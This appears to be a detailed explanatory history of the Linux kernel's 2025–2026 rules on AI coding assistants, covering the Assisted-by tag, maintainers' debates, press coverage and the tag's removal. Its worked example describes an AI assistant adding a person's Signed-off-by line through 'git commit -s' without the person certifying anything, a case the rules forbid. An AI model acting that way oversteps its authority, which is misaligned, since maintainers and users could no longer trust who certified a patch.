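### A worked example

Suppose that Jane Doe runs Smatch, a program that looks for bugs in C code, on an invented filesystem. Smatch warns her about a missing unlock. She asks an AI assistant called ExampleCoder to fix it, reads the result and tests it. Her email could look like this, with the code left out:

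```
  examplefs: release the lock when a read fails

If the disk reports an error, example_read() returns without
  releasing its lock, and the next reader waits forever. Release
  the lock before returning. Smatch found the problem.

  Assisted-by: ExampleCoder:example-2.1 smatch
  Signed-off-by: Jane Doe <jane@example.org>
  ---
  The assistant wrote the fix from Smatch's warning. I checked the
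  other return paths by hand and tested with a failing disk.
```

The two tags follow the assistants document. The sentence about Smatch and the note at the bottom follow the tool guidelines, under which contributors should credit the tool that found a problem and explain how they tested the patch. A maintainer who accepts the patch adds a second Signed-off-by line below Jane's.

These versions of the tags would be wrong:

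| Tags | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| `Signed-off-by: ExampleCoder` | An AI cannot certify the DCO |
| `Assisted-by: ExampleCoder:example-2.1 smatch`, with no sign-off | No person has certified the patch, so the maintainer cannot accept it |
| `Co-developed-by: ExampleCoder`, followed by Jane's sign-off | This tag is for a human co-developer, who would also have to sign |
| `Assisted-by: ExampleCoder`, followed by Jane's sign-off | The model version is missing |
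| `Assisted-by: ExampleCoder:example-2.1 smatch gcc git`, followed by Jane's sign-off | A compiler and Git are basic tools |

The command `git commit -s` adds the user's sign-off automatically. If ExampleCoder ran it on Jane's computer, the patch would carry her name although she had certified nothing. The rule forbids this, because it bars AI agents from adding any Signed-off-by tag, including one in a person's name. But a maintainer could not detect the violation, because the patch would look exactly like the correct version. The tags would also look the same if Jane had signed the patch herself without reading the code.

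### Why an AI assistant might follow the rules

Written rules can affect a coding assistant's output even though software has no legal duties and no reputation to lose. The assistant sends an LLM the user's request together with other text, including files from the project. AI companies train these models to follow instructions in ordinary language, so a rule in a file can have much the same effect as one typed by the user. Levin had made this argument at the summit.

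An AI assistant can follow the rules only if it has read them. Assistants would have automatically loaded the files that Levin proposed in July 2025, but Linux 7.0 has only the notice in the README. If a developer asks an assistant to fix one function, it may open the file containing that function and a few related files but never the README.

If the assistant doesn't read the kernel's rules, it may follow its maker's defaults. Some coding agents add a Co-authored-by line to every change, which is not the tag the kernel project asked for. Jane can avoid this by telling the assistant to read the rules first, if she knows they exist.

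Corbet found that many contributors who had never heard of the tag left it out. Their assistants would have added it if they had reliably read and followed the document. The document did not reach enough of its intended readers, human or AI, though this doesn't show much about how well LLMs follow the rules once they have them.

### How the two documents fit together

In his pull request, Corbet (2026), in *[GIT PULL] Documentation for 7.0*, described the tool guidelines as policies on generative tools and the other file as "a separate document intended for consumption by generative tools". They overlap but differ in several ways:

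| | Tool guidelines | Assistants document |
|---|---|---|
| Length in Linux 7.0 | 109 lines | 59 lines |
| Intended readers | People who contribute | AI assistants and the people who use them |
| Tools covered | All kinds | AI tools, with other analysis programs as optional extras |
| When to disclose | When a tool created a meaningful amount of the patch | When AI tools contribute, with no minimum |
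| Form of disclosure | An explanation, with no set form | A tag in the changelog |
| What maintainers may do | Ask questions, require extra testing, delay or reject the patch | Not covered |

The third and fourth rows can conflict. The tool guidelines don't require a contributor to mention an assistant that only corrects the spelling in a comment. The assistants document has no such exemption, so an assistant that followed it literally would add the tag. The contributor could remove the tag, but only after working out which document applied.

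The two files did not refer to each other until Stoakes's *docs* patch (2026) linked them in July. Before that, an assistant that followed the README would have read about licenses and tags but not about the account of testing that reviewers also expected.

Together, the documents cover three of the four points of agreement that Levin described to the summit. Neither plainly states the fourth, that patches made with no human involvement are not welcome. The tool guidelines say that patches with more generated content will get more scrutiny, and the assistants document requires a person to review and sign. Someone who reads an agent's patch once and signs it has met that requirement, even if the agent chose the problem and wrote the fix and the changelog.

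Neither document provides for enforcement. Nobody at the project is assigned to check for missing tags, and there is no set penalty for leaving one out. Maintainers did not have to keep the tags they received, either. In July 2026, during discussion of Brauner's *coding-assistants* patch (2026), Corbet reported that at least one maintainer deleted them before applying patches.

The documents also give contributors no way to find out beforehand whether a particular maintainer accepts AI-assisted work. Levin's traffic-light setting for each subsystem would have shown this. The documents also don't explain how to check the licensing of code whose origin is unknown.

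### How the press reported the rules

Neowin's *Linux kernel allows AI-assisted code, as long as you follow these rules* traced some of the attention to Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, where it said the "relatively recent" document was making the rounds. Other outlets presented the document as new. Tom's Hardware's *Linux lays down the law on AI-generated code* reported that the project had "finally established" its policy that week, although Torvalds had merged it two months earlier.

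Every patch still needs a person's Signed-off-by tag, and the new Assisted-by tag goes beside it. Open Source For You's *Linux Open Source Greenlights AI Code With Human Liability Rules* made the worst mistake, reporting that AI-generated code "can no longer carry" a Signed-off-by tag and that developers must use Assisted-by instead. A contributor who followed the article would have sent a patch without a sign-off, which no maintainer could accept.

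Both of these outlets also treated the Assisted-by tag as compulsory, although the document uses "should". The README's stronger wording may have encouraged this reading. It's FOSS correctly reported that patches "should" carry the tag.

The Tom's Hardware headline said Linux "says yes to Copilot, no to AI slop", and TechRadar's *Linux rules on using AI-generated code* said Copilot was OK. Neither kernel document mentions Copilot or "AI slop". The only AI product the assistants document names is Claude, in the sample tag. A commenter on the Tom's Hardware article pointed out that its text did not support the headline about Copilot.

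Tom's Hardware also wrote that Torvalds had shut down a debate over outright bans in January. The debate was about how the guidelines should deal with slop, not about a ban, and it continued for days after his message.

The assistants document makes contributors responsible for their patches, but project documentation cannot determine who pays if someone sues. The GPL also disclaims any warranty for the code. Several reports nevertheless treated responsibility as legal liability. According to TechRadar, liability for security flaws and copyright problems "all sits with the contributors personally". A person who submits copied code may well be liable for copyright infringement, but that liability comes from copyright law and existed before the rules.

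Readers of Tom's Hardware discussed what responsibility could mean for people who work for free. One replied that most kernel contributors are paid by their employers, and that maintainers can reject someone's patches, give later ones a lower priority or ban the person from the mailing list, all of which are sanctions the project has always had.

No rule had forbidden AI-written code in Linux before, and neither document requires any maintainer to accept it, so the general message that Linux now allowed it was too simple, though closer to the truth. The assistants document never says that AI-generated code is welcome, but it sets conditions for such code, which implies that some will be accepted.

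It's FOSS also noted that Kroah-Hartman, a leading maintainer, was already working roughly as the rules described. He had used AI to help with fuzzing, which means feeding a program unusual input to see whether it fails. He tried it on the kernel's code for sharing files over a network and sent fixes for the possible problems it found. He kept the work in a branch called "clanker", a mocking word for a robot, and asked reviewers to verify everything independently before trusting it.

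### How other projects' rules compare

Tom's Hardware contrasted Linux with Gentoo, a Linux distribution, and NetBSD, a separate operating system. Gentoo banned AI-generated submissions outright in 2024 over copyright, quality and ethical concerns. NetBSD accepts such code if its core developers approve it in writing beforehand, as It's FOSS reported, although Tom's Hardware described its policy as an outright ban too. NetBSD treats the code as "tainted", a category for code whose license may cause trouble.

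In 2025, Fedora, another Linux distribution, had adopted a policy closer to the kernel's. According to LWN's *Fedora Council approves AI-assisted contributions policy* (2025), contributors must disclose AI use when a significant part of their work comes unchanged from a tool. A Fedora contributor who rewrites most of an LLM's code might not have to disclose it, whereas the kernel's assistants document makes no exception for rewritten code.

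*AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined 1,000 of the most popular active projects on GitHub and found 118 with rules on AI for contributors. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) extended the search to 2,000 projects, added 36 well-known projects and organizations, including the Linux kernel, and found 281 policies in total.

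| | First study (118 policies) | Second study (281 policies) |
|---|---|---|
| Allow or encourage AI help | 78% | 83.3%, for code |
| Discourage or forbid it | 22% discourage it | 14.9% forbid it in code |
| Require disclosure | 51% | 48.8% |
| Require human involvement | 74% | 67.3% require a high level |

The kernel is in the majority on allowing AI and on human involvement. But these percentages cover only projects that have a policy, which were about 12% of the popular projects in each study. The others may accept AI-written code, refuse it or never have discussed it.

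The rise from 78% to 83.3% does not show that projects became more welcoming to AI, because the second study had a different sample and its main negative category was forbidding AI rather than discouraging it. A project that discouraged AI without forbidding it could therefore be counted as opposed to AI in the first study and in favor of it in the second.

Hora and Robbes also used "require disclosure" loosely. They gave Electron, a system for building desktop applications, as an example of a project that requires disclosure, but its policy only encourages contributors to add an Assisted-By line. The kernel's "should" is at least as strong. The researchers also inferred permission from a disclosure rule, much as the press had. Their evidence that Linux explicitly permits AI-generated code was the sentence in the assistants document about tracking AI's role.

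Torvalds saw AI as an ordinary tool, but he wanted developers to mention their tools, including sed. A few projects took the idea further. The database project ClickHouse does not require contributors to disclose AI use because it regards AI as "a normal developer's tool", like a keyboard. Requests, a widely used Python library, tells contributors to remove any tag that names an LLM as co-author and to take ownership of every line.

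Policies were also changing quickly. The second study tracked 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy. Projects had created 84 of them in 2026 and had already revised about half at least once. Levin wrote his document in December 2025, so he had few established examples to copy.

His tag differed from usual practice in two ways. It went in the commit message, while most projects that named a place for disclosure chose the pull request description, which corresponds roughly to a kernel cover letter. Of the 105 places the researchers counted, 28 were commit messages. Projects also tended to ask how the contributor had used AI. Of the 122 items of information requested in the policies, 56 were descriptions of use, 40 were the name of the AI agent and only nine were the model's version. The kernel project stopped asking for the model's version in August 2026.

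## July to September 2026: Torvalds rules out a ban and the disclosure tag is cut back

In mid-2026 Jori Koolstra, a kernel contributor, followed the instructions for AI assistants and named the model in the tags on some clean-up patches. Developers then spent most of July discussing whether the tag was worth having, and Koolstra later wrote that naming the model had triggered the argument. In mid-July Torvalds intervened in a separate dispute about AI reviews.

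### How many patches carried the tag

In its statistics for Linux 7.0, LWN found 31 changes with an Assisted-by tag that named a coding tool. Another 105 were among the more than 12,000 changes then waiting for Linux 7.1. Both figures are under 1% of the changes in their release. In a July 23 blog post, *AI in Linux*, the free software developer Drew DeVault counted just over 1,200 such changes since September 2025 (DeVault, 2026), so most had arrived after Linux 7.0. Linuxiac's later count for Linux 7.3 was higher again.

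| Changes counted | With an Assisted-by tag |
|---|---|
| Linux 7.0, released in April 2026 | 31 |
| Waiting for Linux 7.1 when LWN counted | 105 of more than 12,000 |
| September 2025 to July 23, 2026 | Just over 1,200 |
| Test versions of Linux 7.3 | About 1,850 of 18,533 |

These are minimum figures for AI use, because many contributors left the tag out and at least one maintainer removed it. Part of the rise may come from more people learning that the tag existed. A few tags name older tools. Stoakes searched the kernel's history on July 7 and found 30 Assisted-by lines that mentioned Coccinelle, Sparse, Smatch or Clang.

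### Free advertising

Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*, asked on July 1 why the project wanted to know exactly which assistant a contributor had used. He was irritated that the kernel's history had started to become free advertising for AI companies, and he asked whether anyone planned to publish statistics on the most popular models.

Kicinski had made the same complaint in July 2025, when it was still a prediction, and press coverage had since partly confirmed it. Phoronix's *GitHub Copilot Claude Code helped with graphics wifi Linux driver issues* used the tags to report which products had contributed to a week's fixes.

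Brauner's own preference was to stop asking for disclosure altogether. Apart from core contributors, he wrote, most people did not care and would not disclose anything, and the tag also brought in "undefined legal status". But if the project wanted to keep it, he proposed cutting it down to this:

```
Assisted-by: LLM
```

Reviewers who wanted to take extra care with such patches would still know which ones they were.

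The next day Jeff Layton, another filesystem developer, sent Torvalds and others a patch to remove the request for attribution. His reasons were that not everyone followed the rule, that the names advertised proprietary products, and that it wasn't clear why the project was collecting the information.

### What reviewers did with the information

Kroah-Hartman rejected all three of Layton's reasons. He said that if people were not following the rule, the project should get them to follow it. He didn't care about the product names, and contributors could make one up. He only wanted a "signal" that someone had used an LLM so that he could review the patch accordingly. If he suspected a contributor of using an LLM without disclosing it, he could ask, and if the contributor lied, "that's on them". He said the tag was already useful for many patches in his subsystems.

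Layton asked what he meant to do with the signal. Pinchart answered first and said he used the information to decide how to review a patch and how much priority to give it. He needed it in readable form when the patch arrived, but not necessarily in a tag. Kroah-Hartman said the same was true for him, and that he had no interest in statistics.

Layton argued that if reviewers needed the information only during review, contributors could put it in the cover letter or below the three hyphens. They would have room there to explain how they had used the LLM without cluttering the changelog. Stoakes preferred a standard tag because maintainers could spot it and search for it more easily than "vague paragraphs".

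Stoakes's point supports having a standard line, but that line could just as well go below the hyphens. Koolstra had no preference between the two places. In 2025 Rostedt and Cook had defended a permanent record because it would help trace faulty tools and audit the code. Kroah-Hartman and Pinchart defended disclosure for a purpose that ends once a maintainer accepts the patch.

### How much help, and what kind

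Hildenbrand, who had suggested the name "Assisted-by" a year earlier, found the tag of little use in his daily work. If a patch had no tag, he wrote, he did not know whether the sender had used an LLM, partly because the document only said "should". If it had one, he still didn't know what the LLM had done, which was what he cared about. Stoakes thought even the existing tag was worth keeping, because it let a reviewer start a conversation with contributors who admitted using an LLM and point the others to a rule.

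Boris Burkov, another developer, suspected that people disagreed about the tag because nobody had settled how much help it took to need one. He listed seven levels:

| What the developer used AI for | Would Burkov add the tag? |
|---|---|
| Writing the whole patch from a single request | Yes |
| Writing the patch, with the developer carefully checking every line | Yes |
| Exploring possible designs before writing the code by hand | No |
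| Debugging or reproducing a fault before fixing it by hand | No |
| Reviewing a patch the developer had written | No |
| Researching existing code | No |
| Reading the AI summary at the top of a Google search | No |

He was willing to change his practice for the three middle rows, but expected that almost every patch would then count as AI-assisted, making the distinction meaningless. The rules gave him little help, because the assistants document set no minimum amount of AI use for the tag, while under the tool guidelines contributors were supposed to credit a tool that had found the problem. A developer who fixed a bug by hand after an LLM found it would therefore have to mention the LLM under the tool guidelines, and could reasonably wonder whether the assistants document also required the tag.

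Ts'o wrote that the project should let developers leave out the model's name, because some might be using unreleased products whose names were not public. He also thought the program around the model was becoming as relevant as the model itself, since a developer can run several models in one coding tool. The original format had room for both names but did not let a developer withhold either.

Chehab saw no more reason to credit an LLM than a compiler or a search engine, and cared only that a patch met his standards. He said bad AI-written patches were usually easy to spot because they had useless comments, needless rewrites, and descriptions that read like the work of a "former literature professor" in a first programming job. If people wanted labels, they could teach Sashiko to detect AI-written patches and add a warning, which he thought would be more reliable than asking contributors.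 He offered no test of that claim, and a maintainer who recognizes clumsy AI patches can't know how many well-written ones he has failed to recognize.

Chehab instead wanted a rule against submitting an LLM's output unchanged. His proposed text began, "All patches shall be written or reviewed and modified by a human", with an exception for trivial changes such as spelling corrections. Taken literally, it would have required a person to change an LLM's patch even if it was already correct.

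Pinchart suggested keeping the tag but replacing the product's name with a short note on its use, and Hildenbrand turned the idea into a draft. This was one of his examples:

```
Assisted-by: LLM # translate patch description
```

Contributors could still name the product and model if they wanted to.

Hildenbrand's draft also required contributors to add the tag if they had used AI to generate "significant portions" of the code, comments or description. This answered both Burkov's question and Hildenbrand's own, though "significant" is no more precise than the "substantial" in Gilbert's 2025 proposal. Stoakes liked the draft but advised sending the uncontroversial part first and leaving the "must" requirement for later.

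### Whether honesty paid

Babka wanted to drop the tag because nobody could enforce it. A contributor could deny using an LLM even when the signs were obvious, he wrote, and the memory management developers had probably seen this happen. The penalty then fell on people who disclosed, "so obviously they won't". He wanted the project to help maintainers use their own judgment and give low priority to apparent slop without fear of being called irresponsible.

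Pinchart replied that hiding AI use carried a penalty too, because maintainers rely on trust and anyone they caught deceiving them could expect closer scrutiny or rejection afterwards. He hoped that most people who knew about the rule would obey it, and added that if LLMs saved as much time as their supporters claimed, a slightly harder review should be a minor drawback. But contributors who disclose AI use face extra scrutiny at once, while those who hide it face scrutiny only if a maintainer becomes suspicious and turns out to be right.

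Stoakes had tried to apply Pinchart's penalty by telling someone, on what he considered overwhelming evidence of slop, that they would have to rebuild trust. Other developers disagreed, which led to a "very long and draining discussion". He therefore still wanted clear permission to impose the penalty, although the January guidelines had included the sentence he asked for about rejecting undefended work. He expected newcomers to start with no trust in future, which he thought "sucks", but he called the problem existential for open source.

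Kroah-Hartman used the rule much as Stoakes had described. In mid-July he received 61 patches for a Wi-Fi driver in the staging area, about four times the recommended limit for one series. None disclosed AI use. After some criticism, the sender explained that an LLM had suggested ways to restructure the code, drafted some of the longer changelogs and helped replace one of the driver's security functions with the kernel's own. Kroah-Hartman told him that the kernel's documentation required him to say so in the patches.

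Ten days later someone apologized to him for leaving the attribution off three fixes for a USB driver. An LLM had found the faults and written the patches and the changelog. The sender had run the build, reviewed the results, chosen what to submit and signed it. Kroah-Hartman objected that the LLM had done "_all_ the work" and that the sender could not rely on it to be correct.

This person had left out the tag but had otherwise done roughly what the assistants document required, by reviewing the code, signing off and accepting responsibility. Kroah-Hartman expected more. In both cases he got the information without a tag, so the cases are better evidence for having a rule to cite than for the tag's value as the signal he had described to Layton.

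### The shorter tag

On July 22 Corbet reposted Brauner's patch with a calmer changelog. By then Stoakes, Layton and Koolstra had all offered Reviewed-by tags, although Layton had wanted to remove the disclosure tag and Stoakes had wanted to keep it. Corbet was still nervous about applying the patch. He did not think it was his role to set this kind of policy, and he wanted to be sure there was a consensus.

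Corbet had copied in the Technical Advisory Board, which he saw as the source of the policy, and asked whether it accepted the change. He had also copied in a maintainer, whom he did not name, who had been stripping Assisted-by tags from patches. Corbet thought this practice "would seem to undermine the whole policy" and asked whether the shorter tag would be enough to end it. The shorter tag might be enough if the maintainer objected to advertising, but it gave no reason to stop to someone who thought the kernel's history should not record AI use at all.

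Hildenbrand and Chehab approved the patch too. Ryabitsev mentioned an experiment with his b4 tool, in which he had taught an AI agent to record what it had been used for:

```
Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]
```

He said this was easy to set up but did not ask Corbet to include it. The project adopted the simpler form in August. The change added two lines to the assistants document and removed six. The example that had named Claude became "Assisted-by: LLM coccinelle sparse", and the word "should" stayed.

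Developers found it easier to agree on removing the model's name than on what should replace it. The new tag addressed the complaint about advertising and Ts'o's point about secret names. But it no longer distinguished between LLMs, so Rostedt could not use it as he had planned, to find every patch that a particular faulty assistant had worked on. It also still did not show how the contributor had used the LLM, as Hildenbrand had wanted.

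### What provoked Torvalds

Meanwhile, developers on the mailing list for cameras and other media devices discussed connecting Sashiko, the AI review program, to Patchwork, which maintainers use to track patches. A Russian news report, *Линус Торвальдс предложил противникам использования ИИ форкнуть Linux или уйти* (2026), gives the fullest account of the exchange. Pinchart asked that nobody forward Sashiko's comments to a patch's author until a person had checked them. He argued that maintainers who wanted to use the reviews should pick out the real problems themselves, so that authors did not have to sort through false alarms. He cited the Software Freedom Conservancy's recommendations on generative AI.

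Gushchin, Sashiko's main developer, answered that the program could hardly relieve overloaded maintainers if people had to check every message. He also called the Conservancy's recommendations "anti-LLM in general", according to HotHardware's *Linux Creator Linus Torvalds To Anti-AI Devs*. Torvalds replied to that remark on the evening of July 14, Pacific time.

Pinchart and Gushchin disagreed about whether the maintainer or the author should read Sashiko's reviews first. Pinchart had not asked for a ban on Sashiko, or on AI in general. The better order depends largely on how many of the comments are wrong. Sashiko's documentation, based on limited manual checks, puts false positives "well within 20% range", with most of those in a gray zone. Stoakes had estimated 50% and Kozlowski 80–90%. An author wastes little time reading the comments directly if the lowest figure is right, but at the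 highest, a volunteer may have to refute eight or nine of every ten.

The same people had discussed a similar issue in May. Ts'o pointed out then that Intel's test robot was closed source and sent its reports straight to the main mailing list, but hardly anyone complained because the reports were so useful. He added, though, that the number of false positives had to be low enough.

### Torvalds's case against an anti-AI kernel

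Torvalds agreed that the position Gushchin had described was anti-LLM, and wrote that it was not the Linux kernel's position. He acknowledged that some people really disliked AI, but on this he was willing to "absolutely put my foot down as the top-level maintainer". Linux was "not one of those anti-AI projects", and anyone who had a problem with that could "do the open-source thing and fork it" (copy the code and develop a separate version) or "just walk away". Virtualization Review's *Linux Creator Plants Foot on AI Open Source Contribution Issue* (2026) reproduced most of the message.

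His first reason was that AI had proved useful. He called it a tool like the others that developers use, and "clearly a useful one". He conceded that this might not have been so clear a year earlier, and that other questions remained open, such as how the economics of AI would turn out. But he thought anyone who still doubted its usefulness had obviously not tried it.

He also accepted that AI could be "a somewhat painful tool", because it added to maintainers' work and kept finding embarrassing bugs. In May he had told people who found bugs with AI that somebody else had probably found the same ones, according to GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great* (2026). He wanted them to write a patch and add something to what the AI had done, instead of sending "a random report with no real understanding". At a conference in Mumbai in July, he said it could take hours to tell an invented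 bug report from a real one. It's FOSS's *Linus Torvalds Spent Years Dismissing AI, Only to Vouch for It* reports that he also took back an earlier estimate that AI made developers ten times as productive, which he admitted was a guess.

None of this persuaded Torvalds that the project should avoid the tools. In the July 14 message, he compared people who wanted to avoid them to someone with their head in the sand, singing so as not to hear. He said the answer was to make LLMs help maintainers "instead of just causing them pain". He was not forcing anyone to use AI, but he would "very loudly ignore" people who argued that others should not use it. He added that AI made mistakes, but that critics should look in the mirror because natural intelligence was not always that great either.

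Torvalds ended the message by writing that the kernel "has been and will continue to be about the technology". He called working with other people a side benefit, though an important and often motivating one. He said Linux was not "some kind of 'social warrior' project". Its developers worked in the open because this produced better technology, "not because of religious reasons", and they based decisions primarily on technical merit, "not fear of new tools".

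In January Torvalds had wanted the documentation to stay neutral. Now he was taking a side on whether AI was useful, and he had better evidence because maintainers had since merged many AI-assisted fixes. That evidence is a strong reason not to forbid the tools, but it doesn't settle Pinchart's question. Torvalds wanted LLMs to spare maintainers pain, and Pinchart worried that they would do so by putting more of the burden on authors.

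### The opponents' case

DeVault began his reply by saying that until recently, people who objected to AI could write their patches without it. Now that Sashiko was reviewing patches, he wrote, there was "a growing expectation" that contributors would respond to comments from an AI. This is a good answer to Torvalds's assurance that he was not forcing anybody. Morton had already proposed to require such responses in memory management, and a contributor there could not avoid AI just by writing patches without it.

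He also called the advice to fork Linux disingenuous. He thought nobody could assemble enough people with the time, money and knowledge to maintain a separate kernel at the pace Linux changes. He argued that Torvalds knew this, because the project deliberately makes separate versions hard to maintain, for example by freely changing the kernel's internal interfaces. Torvalds was right that the license lets anyone copy the code and start a fork. But a fork that wanted to exclude AI-written code would also have to identify it, and the only systematic record was a tag that many contributors left out.

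DeVault thought Torvalds's appeal to technical merit was hypocritical. He argued that the kernel's license was a political choice as well as a technical one, because it makes companies share code that they might prefer to keep private. He also pointed out that Torvalds had given moral reasons for opposing version 3 of the GPL when the Free Software Foundation released it, and concluded that Torvalds could not now rule such reasons out. In his message, Torvalds had called technical merit the "primary" basis for decisions, which leaves some room for others, but he gave no hint of when those would count.

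DeVault was willing to believe that Sashiko's reviews offered good insights, but he objected to the harm done to people outside the project. He argued that AI companies were driving up hardware prices, so some people could no longer afford a machine to run the improved kernel on. Data centers used electricity and water and added to carbon emissions. By adopting the tools, Linux also lent its reputation to the companies that make them. He did not estimate how much of this harm came from reviewing kernel patches, which probably accounts for a tiny share of the industry's total. Even a tiny share does some harm, though, and judging the tools on technical merit alone would ignore it.

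Others objected to how the models were trained. According to Virtualization Review, Red Hat had noted that some open source developers saw them as "plagiarism machines" because companies trained them on open source code without following its licenses. Careful review and sign-offs can't resolve this complaint, because it applies even if an LLM never copies a line into the kernel.

### Rules that an employee can point to

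Lyude Paul, a developer at Red Hat, argued for limits on different grounds. Most kernel developers work for companies, and some employers press their staff to use AI. A rule that a person must "own" the code does not help an employee who thinks the tool is wrong for the job, because the employer can tell them both to use it and to take responsibility for the result. Paul argued that for many people who need their jobs, more specific guidelines might be the only way they could "be responsible with their contributions without repercussion from employers". Corbet, who found most of the threads on LLMs depressing, recommended her message on social media.

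In a reply, dalias at first took her to mean that limits would put employees in a difficult position, and called that "bullshit". dalias wrote that a company that wants its patches in Linux has to meet the project's terms, so the project has the leverage, and an employee can blame the project for the refusal. Babka pointed out that this was Paul's own argument, and dalias accepted that.

Bennée then wrote that QEMU had adopted its original ban partly for a similar reason. The project, he said, had worried that employers would force engineers to "vibe code" their contributions, letting an AI write them with little checking. Its published reasons had been purely legal. By July QEMU was trying to move toward the "own the code" approach that Paul considered too weak.

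Her argument shows a gap in Torvalds's assurance, since an employer can require someone to use AI even if the project does not. It also suggests that a limit on the size or type of change would be more useful than a general warning about careful review. A manager can answer the warning by telling the employee to review carefully, but a specific limit is harder to argue with. Such a rule would protect people only where employers respected it, and a company could still tell its staff to leave out the tag. Nobody in the discussion had figures on how many developers were under this kind of pressure.

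### The staging rule

In early August Kroah-Hartman adopted a limit of this kind for the staging drivers, which he maintains. He wrote on social media that LLM-generated or LLM-assisted patches were "not allowed", with an exception for security bugs. It's FOSS's *While Torvalds Makes Peace With AI in Linux* reports that he was reacting to an "onslaught" of such patches.

His reason was about training new developers and had little to do with copyright or code quality. Staging is full of simple clean-up jobs on which they can learn how the process works. Someone who used an LLM for these jobs was "EXPLICITLY defeating the whole purpose" of keeping the code there, he wrote, as quoted in Linux Pro Magazine's *The Linux Kernel Dev Staging Area Now Rejects AI-Generated Patches* (2026). An experienced developer with an LLM could probably have finished many of them in an afternoon, leaving newcomers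 nothing to practice on.

Kroah-Hartman wanted anyone sending a security fix for a driver to prove that they had tested the problem on the hardware the driver controls. He considered LLMs very good at finding suspicious code, but estimated that at least a third of their results were wrong or harmful even with the best tools. Requiring a test restores some of the effort that LLMs had removed, because a person can generate fixes for fifty drivers in a day but is unlikely to own all fifty devices.

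Kroah-Hartman did not oppose AI. He used it for some of his own fixes, which he labelled "clanker", and other contributors had begun sending patches with the same label. A month earlier he had defended the disclosure tag because it let him decide how to review AI-assisted patches, but in staging he now refused nearly all of them.

The rule came three weeks after Torvalds promised to ignore people who argued against others using AI. It was compatible with that promise because both the January guidelines and the summit's agreement left maintainers free to refuse AI-assisted patches. Kroah-Hartman's decision covered only staging, so the same contributor could send an AI-assisted patch to another subsystem.

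Enforcement had become no easier. One person replying to Kroah-Hartman asked what would stop people from trying until they caught him off guard, since many seemed more interested in adding a line to their résumé than in joining the community.

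## October to December 2026: maintainers decide to drop the disclosure tag

The 2026 Maintainers Summit took place in Prague on October 8. LLMs were the main topic, and the roughly 30 developers present agreed to stop asking for the Assisted-by tag, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026), which draws on LWN's report of the meeting.

The maintainers still wanted to know how contributors had made their patches, but they agreed that this information "does not need to be recorded in the changelog" (LWN, quoted in LPAR). They suggested putting it in the cover letter instead, as Ryabitsev had proposed in July 2025. Torvalds had told the 2025 summit that no tag was needed, but at the time he expected developers to put the information in the changelog.

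### Why maintainers gave up on the tag

LWN counted 1,884 changes with the tag in the test versions of Linux 7.3, about 10% of a record total. Linux 7.0 had only 31. Maintainers dropped the tag when contributors were using it more than ever, but they believed the real share of AI-assisted work was much higher than 10%. Airlie, the graphics maintainer, guessed that about 90% of contributors were using LLMs.

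The two percentages measure different things. Someone who uses an LLM for one patch in ten, or only to research existing code, would count towards Airlie's 90% but might rarely need the tag. His guess therefore suggests that reviewers could infer very little from a missing tag, but it doesn't show that most patches lacked a tag they should have had.

Some contributors had never read the disclosure rule. Others knew about it but didn't disclose their use of AI, partly because they feared a backlash, and few maintainers asked. Corbet wanted the meeting to choose between enforcing the rule and abandoning it. Torvalds suspected that shame kept many people from disclosing, and worried that a compulsory tag might put them off using AI. Brauner said the tag was now pointless. Khan still found it useful, but the others thought it was no longer needed.

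Thomas Gleixner, another senior maintainer, half-joked that the project should add a "Not-assisted-by" tag. Bergmann said it would help him decide whom to spend time on. The tag would have the same weakness, since a contributor could add it to a patch that an LLM had written.

The reasons for dropping the tag also apply to its replacement. A contributor who never read the rule about the tag probably won't read one about cover letters, and someone who fears a hostile reviewer has the same reason not to mention AI use in either. But a cover letter gives contributors who do disclose their AI use room to explain it.

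### Levin's patch and whether it was merged

Levin, who had written the instructions that introduced the tag, announced the decision on October 9 in an email to the main kernel mailing list. He wrote that the summit had reached a consensus to deprecate the tag, and he attached a patch removing it from the documentation.

The patch mattered because the kernel's documentation had become stricter since the assistants document first said that contributors "should" add the tag. By July 2026 *Submitting patches* said that contributors who had used an advanced coding tool "need to" acknowledge it with the tag, and that "Failure to do so may impede the acceptance of your work." Layton had tried to delete this section in July.

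Linuxiac reported that Kroah-Hartman, who had defended the tag in July, now supported removing the requirement. Contributors can still use a cover letter to give him the signal he had wanted. Levin's revised patch also removed the code that handled the tag in checkpatch, but left the tool guidelines unchanged. The discussion ran to more than 50 messages and was still going a week later.

News sites disagreed about what had happened:

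| Report | What it told readers | Was it right? |
|---|---|---|
| Posch, October 15 | Maintainers had decided to drop the requirement fully, and the change seemed certain to go ahead | Yes, about the tag |
| Linuxiac, October 16 | Maintainers supported the change but had not merged it | Yes, on that date |
| Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026), October 17 | People no longer had to declare their use of AI | No, because the tool guidelines still asked for an explanation |

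By October 26 the change was in the main kernel. The Russian security news site SecurityLab reported that day, in *Linux перестанет спрашивать, писал ли код ИИ* (2026), that developers had removed the tag requirement from the documentation and checkpatch, and linked to the change in Torvalds's tree. Contributors no longer had to add the tag, but the project still expected them to disclose substantial use of AI.

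Slashdot's headline was also misleading about who could benefit. The requirement had applied to everyone who sent patches, and so did its removal.

### What the cover letter keeps and what it loses

Reviewers read the cover letter before or alongside the patches, so disclosure there can still affect how closely they look. It can also be more detailed than the tag, which since August had been just "Assisted-by: LLM". According to SecurityLab, contributors should explain which tools they used, what the tools did and how a person checked the result.

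A single patch usually has no cover letter. Its author can write the same explanation below the three hyphens, which also keeps it out of the permanent record.

Supporters of a permanent record had wanted it for tasks such as tracing a faulty assistant's patches or auditing AI-assisted code later. In July 2026 Corbet added that, after an adverse court ruling about a particular LLM, the project could identify the changes that model might have tainted. He also gave the example of a model that turned out to be prone to certain security faults, but said he could not guess whether either use would ever matter.

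The project gave up this information in two stages. The table assumes that the contributor disclosed the AI use and followed the rules of the time:

| What someone might want to know | Original tag, with the model's name | "Assisted-by: LLM", from August 2026 | Cover letter, from October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did an LLM help with the patch under review? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What did the LLM do? | No | No | Yes, if the contributor explains |
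| Which changes in the code's history had help from any LLM? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Which had help from one particular model? | Yes | No | No |

The August change had already ended Corbet's searches for a particular model in new patches, and the October change ended the broader search that Cook had wanted for security audits.

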